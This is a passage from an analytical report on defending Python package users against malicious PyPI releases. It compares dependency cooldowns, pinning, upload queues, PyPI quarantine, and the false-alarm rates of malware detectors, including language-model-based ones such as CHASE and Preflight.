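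| Malicious releases of Ultralytics, LiteLLM, Telnyx, mistralai and agent-framework | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them |
| Trivy's GitHub actions, March 2026 | Fails, because the attackers moved existing tags | Stops it if the workflow names exact commits | Fails if it relies on the version's original date |
| DeepSeek lookalikes, removed the same day | Fails | Fails | Stops them |
| Fake ChatGPT and Claude clients, on PyPI for about a year | Fails | Fails | Fails after three days |

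Pins and lock files don't protect against lookalike packages, because the user has chosen the wrong package to begin with. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider also treats Trivy as a different kind of attack from LiteLLM, because the Trivy attackers replaced existing versions. PyPI advises projects to identify the actions in their workflows by commit checksum, which an attacker can't reassign to different code.

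Nightly builds fit poorly with pinned versions, waiting periods and malware detection. A developer who wants today's build has to update the lock file today, and a one-week waiting period means testing week-old code.

### How many LiteLLM installs took the newest version?

PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. It started from LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the middle of that range is about 1,700 installs a minute. The malicious versions were available for 152 minutes:

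- Expected installs: 1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000
- Share that fetched a malicious version: 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46 percent

At 15 million installs a week the share would be 53 percent, and at 20 million it would be 39 percent.

This calculation assumes that LiteLLM's traffic during the attack matched its weekly average. The attack began at 3:39 a.m. in California on a Tuesday, so the true rate could have been higher or lower. The share would be 61 percent if traffic was a quarter below average and 37 percent if it was a quarter above.

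The calculation also assumes that every download is an install and that every install of an older version was pinned. But another package's requirements can keep LiteLLM at an older version even if the user pinned nothing, and PyPI's count may miss installs from pip's cache. Like other download figures, the result measures installs rather than people.

Even at the low end, more than a third of installs had no protection against a malicious new release, so PyPI had very little time to react.

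### The case for waiting

Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, after examining ten prominent attacks from the previous two years. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that attackers usually had less than a week before being detected. Woodruff estimated that waiting would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent, at no cost.

Waits shorter than the usually recommended week would also have stopped many attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the malicious axios releases were discovered after about three hours, and that those in another npm attack, s1ngularity, were available for about four hours. A twelve-hour wait would have blocked both. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed.

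These figures probably overstate how well cooldowns work, because they come from discovered attacks, mostly on popular packages. The PyPI package that stole Amazon credentials for more than three and a half years would have outlasted any practical wait. Datadog Security Labs also expects patient attackers to delay the malicious behaviour until the usual waiting period is over. A scanner that reads the code might still find the malicious code during the wait, but one that only runs the package might not.

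### Late security fixes

A cooldown also delays fixes for known flaws. One of Brockmeier's readers argued that language models make this delay more dangerous, since an attacker can use one to work out what a fix repairs and quickly write an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't installed it. Another replied that most reported flaws don't matter to most users, because other parts of their systems already block the attack. Which argument applies can depend on whether the software is exposed to the internet.

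Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, and the similar tool Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Installers have no such exception, so the user has to notice the fix and override the wait. In pip, a user can set the wait to zero for one command, but that also removes it for any other packages the command installs. uv allows exceptions for individual packages.

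Savio argues in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* that a flat cooldown can deadlock with tools that scan for known vulnerabilities. For example, a company's scanner might reject the old version of a package while its installer blocks the fixed one for being too new. The company then can't build its software until the wait ends or someone adds an exception. Savio doesn't think a user-level override solves this. Exceptions for exact versions seem workable, but someone has to maintain them.

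Letting maintainers mark a release as urgent to shorten its waiting period would be risky, since an attacker who had taken over the project could do it too. A reader suggested requiring a public vulnerability report for urgent releases. Anyone can file one, but the report would draw attention to the release, which an attacker usually wants to avoid.

### If everyone waits

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who use cooldowns benefit from other people's suffering. People who install immediately act as unpaid testers, and those who wait are safe only because someone else got hacked first. Paterson argues that if everyone waited a week, attacks would go unnoticed for a week longer.

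Woodruff accepted the term "free-riding" but said that cooldown users mostly free-ride on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. In the forum thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (carlana), he cited Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that scanning companies had detected without needing victims. He also thought it unrealistic that everybody would adopt a cooldown.

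LiteLLM is a poor example for Woodruff's argument. According to Integrity360, researchers noticed the March attack because the malware crashed their own machine, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. Users' complaints also led to the discovery of the Ultralytics miner. Microsoft's agent-framework is a much better example for his argument, because Endor Labs' scanner flagged each malicious version within three minutes. A scanner that fetches every new release works just as fast if all the users are waiting. Wider use of cooldowns would therefore do little harm where scanners are good, but could delay the discovery of malware that only becomes apparent on a real user's machine.

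Paterson's alternative is an upload queue, in which the index would hold each new release for some days before distributing it to ordinary users. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the index would notify the maintainers. A stolen upload token would be less useful to an attacker, because the real owners could stop the release before anyone installed it. The queue would also protect every user without requiring them to change any settings.

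Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better but pointed out that developers are used to instant publication. One reader described adding a feature to a library and using it in another project the same day, which would be awkward if several packages in a row each had to wait. A queue would also need a fast route for security fixes. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

### What pip and uv support

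Both pip and uv now have cooldowns, which exclude releases newer than a set age, but users have to turn them on. Without one, uv normally tries to use the latest compatible version.

| Tool | Support | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| uv | `exclude-newer` accepts a date or, since December 2025, a duration | No |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` accepts a date since version 26.0, or a number of days since 26.1 | No |
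| pnpm | One-day wait since version 11 | Yes, but loosely |
| Dependabot | Three-day wait since July 2026 | Yes, except for security updates |

*What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) presented pip's age-limit option in January as a way to debug broken dependencies and make builds reproducible. The first version accepted only a fixed date, so users who wanted a rolling waiting period had to keep changing the date. Willison (2026) tested the improved version in April by asking for a release of the llm package at least four days old, and pip skipped the one he had published three days earlier. Pip can now also install from the standard pylock.toml lock file, although that feature is experimental. According to PyPA's *Announcement* of pip 26.2, the age limit applies to those installs too.

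PyPI recommends setting the cooldown once for the whole machine so that users don't have to remember it for each command. The cooldown requires each file's upload time, which some indexes don't provide. For this reason, the sample uv configuration in Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* exempts one package, which the cooldown therefore doesn't protect.

pnpm's default is loose in the sense that it installs a younger release if nothing older fits the request. It would therefore accept a lookalike uploaded an hour ago, because that package has no older release. If users set the waiting period themselves, recent versions of pnpm enforce it strictly.

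Little is known about how many projects use cooldowns. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes the evidence for Dependabot's feature as limited. GitHub turned the feature on by default, which has probably increased adoption more than any advice could.

### How PyPI blocks a reported package

Cooldowns only help if somebody removes the malware before the wait ends. PyPI has let users report a project as malware through its website since 2024, and security researchers who scan new packages have faster channels. PyPI gives more weight to reports from trusted reporters, and these can trigger an automatic quarantine, which blocks downloads while staff review the project.

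Automatic quarantine is risky because quarantining a popular package by mistake would break installations around the world. Giving more weight to reporters with a good record makes it harder for a group of fake accounts to trigger such a mistake.

In March, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 of the 119,000 malicious downloads happened after that report. Three days later, the automatic system took even longer with Telnyx, and PyPI doesn't explain why. A single early report may not have been enough to trigger the block.

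### How detectors work, and how well

The simplest detectors look for suspicious patterns in code. GuardDog, a widely used example, flags behavior such as starting other programs or downloading files. Many legitimate packages do both, so such rules produce many false alarms. PyPI began a malware-scanning trial in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because of false alarms.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, trained a classifier made of many decision trees. It counts features such as encoded text, web addresses and calls to 215 sensitive functions, and checks for suspicious sequences, such as reading information about the machine and then contacting a server. The classifier scores each package, and the operator sets the minimum score that raises an alert.

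The study's most useful test covered 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 were malicious. At a strict setting, the detector found 92 of the malicious releases and raised 81 false alarms, while at a looser setting it found 180 and raised 781 false alarms. These detection rates may be too high, because the 216 include only malware that a public database listed or one of the detectors flagged, and any malware they all missed was counted as harmless.

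An earlier version of the detector, set to flag 1 percent of harmless packages, found 95 percent of the malware in a standard research collection but only about 69 percent on PyPI. Attackers can also disguise their code. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote the malicious packages to do the same things in less recognisable ways, detection in the laboratory fell from 95 to 24 percent. Training on disguised examples raised it to 87 percent, but only against the same kinds of disguise.

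Language models can be used to assess what a piece of code is for, which should help distinguish malware from legitimate packages that resemble it. Toda and Mori's CHASE system divides the work between several model agents. A supervisor agent plans the investigation, one worker decodes hidden code, and another looks up web addresses and downloads later stages of the attack. Ordinary programs handle tasks that models often get wrong, such as copying long checksums.

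CHASE found 492 of 500 malicious packages in one run and wrongly flagged 2 of the 2,475 harmless ones it finished analysing. It timed out on the other eight malicious packages but identified them all when Toda and Mori ran it again. Both false alarms involved insecure code that was not malicious. On the same packages, GuardDog found 85.4 percent of the malware and wrongly flagged 206 of 2,500 harmless packages.

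CHASE's test was easier than PyPI's real traffic in some ways. All the malware came from a collection of known cases, and every package had both files that CHASE checks first. Montaruli and colleagues' detector found 92 malicious packages at its strict setting, and 38 of them had their malicious code in a file other than those two. CHASE reads such a file only if the package's main file imports it, and it skips startup files.

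Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, used existing tools' mistakes to build PyGuard, a detector that distinguishes harmless from malicious sequences of actions. PyGuard raised 2 false alarms, compared with 1,927 to 2,117 for existing tools, and found 219 previously unknown malicious packages. Its 99.5 percent accuracy is less informative than it appears, because a detector that declared every release harmless would have been 99.8 percent accurate on Montaruli and colleagues' live data.

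*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models without special tools, using different prompts and settings. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51 percent of the configurations more than half of their alerts were false. Average F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 across the models. Results depended heavily on the prompt, and adding worked examples made most models much worse.

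That detection test used only 103 files, ten of them malicious, so missing one malicious file changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. The best model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the test included no newer commercial model. The test is good evidence that a badly chosen prompt can ruin a detector, but we can't infer much from it about what current models can do.

### What a false-alarm rate means for PyPI

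PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, and Montaruli and colleagues' data contain about six malicious releases a day. Suppose that six of 750 new projects a day are malicious. GuardDog had a false-alarm rate of 8.2 percent in CHASE's test, so it would wrongly flag about 61 of the 744 harmless projects. It finds 85 percent of the malware, so it would correctly flag about five of the six malicious projects. Only about one alert in 13 would be right.

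| Detector | False alarms a day | Malicious projects found a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 61 | 5.1 | 8% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, looser setting | 6.3 | 5.0 | 44% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, strict setting | 0.7 | 2.6 | 80% |
| CHASE | 0.6 | 5.9 | 91% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because GuardDog and CHASE scanned a prepared collection and the other detector scanned live releases. CHASE's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Two errors in 2,475 packages are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 percent, which would mean around two false alarms a day.

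Checking only new projects would also miss every hijacked release of an established package, including LiteLLM's. A detector that checks all releases has to examine about 2,500 a day in the live data, more than three times as many as one that checks only new projects. At the strict setting, Montaruli and colleagues' detector raised 2.2 false alarms and 2.5 correct ones a day.

At a minute each, reviewing all the alerts from the strict setting would take about 33 minutes a week, more than the 20 minutes that PyPI's maintainers had said they could spend. Montaruli and colleagues say the strict setting fits within that limit, but they count only the false alarms, which take about 15 minutes, and a reviewer doesn't know in advance which alerts are false. The full workload is still manageable, especially now that PyPI has paid security staff, but the strict setting misses more than half of the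 malware. The looser setting would produce about 26 alerts a day.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. CHASE takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package but can analyse ten at once on one graphics processor, so 2,500 releases would take about 19 hours. Toda and Mori suggest using a fast scanner first and sending only suspicious packages to CHASE, which would take much less time.

A company can tolerate a higher false alarm rate than PyPI because it has fewer packages to check. Montaruli and colleagues followed 584 dependencies of a large software company over the same 37 days. At a setting that had caught about 90 percent of the malware on PyPI, their detector raised 46 false alarms, or just over one a day. None of the dependencies was attacked in that period, so the test couldn't measure how much malware the detector would catch at the company. A company that already uses a cooldown could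 do these checks while it waits.

### Testing a release with the user's own program

Preflight, the system by Jandali and colleagues, checks only whether a new version of a package behaves suspiciously when a particular program uses it. It finds the package functions that the program calls, has a language model write a short test that calls them, and runs the test in an isolated environment. Where possible, it does the same with an earlier version and compares the results. It treats a new network connection or an unexpected program starting up as evidence of malware.

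Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on releases from four real attacks and on 100 harmless packages. It raised no false alarms, but with only 100 harmless packages, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 percent. It caught Ultralytics 8.3.41 by creating a YOLO model, which started the miner. A simpler test that only imported Ultralytics found nothing.

The result for durabletask is less convincing. Preflight had no earlier version to compare it with and flagged the package as malicious after detecting three network addresses, two of which belonged to the test environment.

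Preflight classified LiteLLM 1.82.7 as malicious for a program that ran LiteLLM's proxy server and as clean for one that only used LiteLLM to contact a model. Each verdict was correct for its program, since the stealer ran only when something loaded the proxy module. But the clean verdict would be dangerous if a user took it as approval of the package, because another program on the same machine might run the proxy. Jandali and colleagues did not test version 1.82.8, whose startup file would have run the stealer in both programs.
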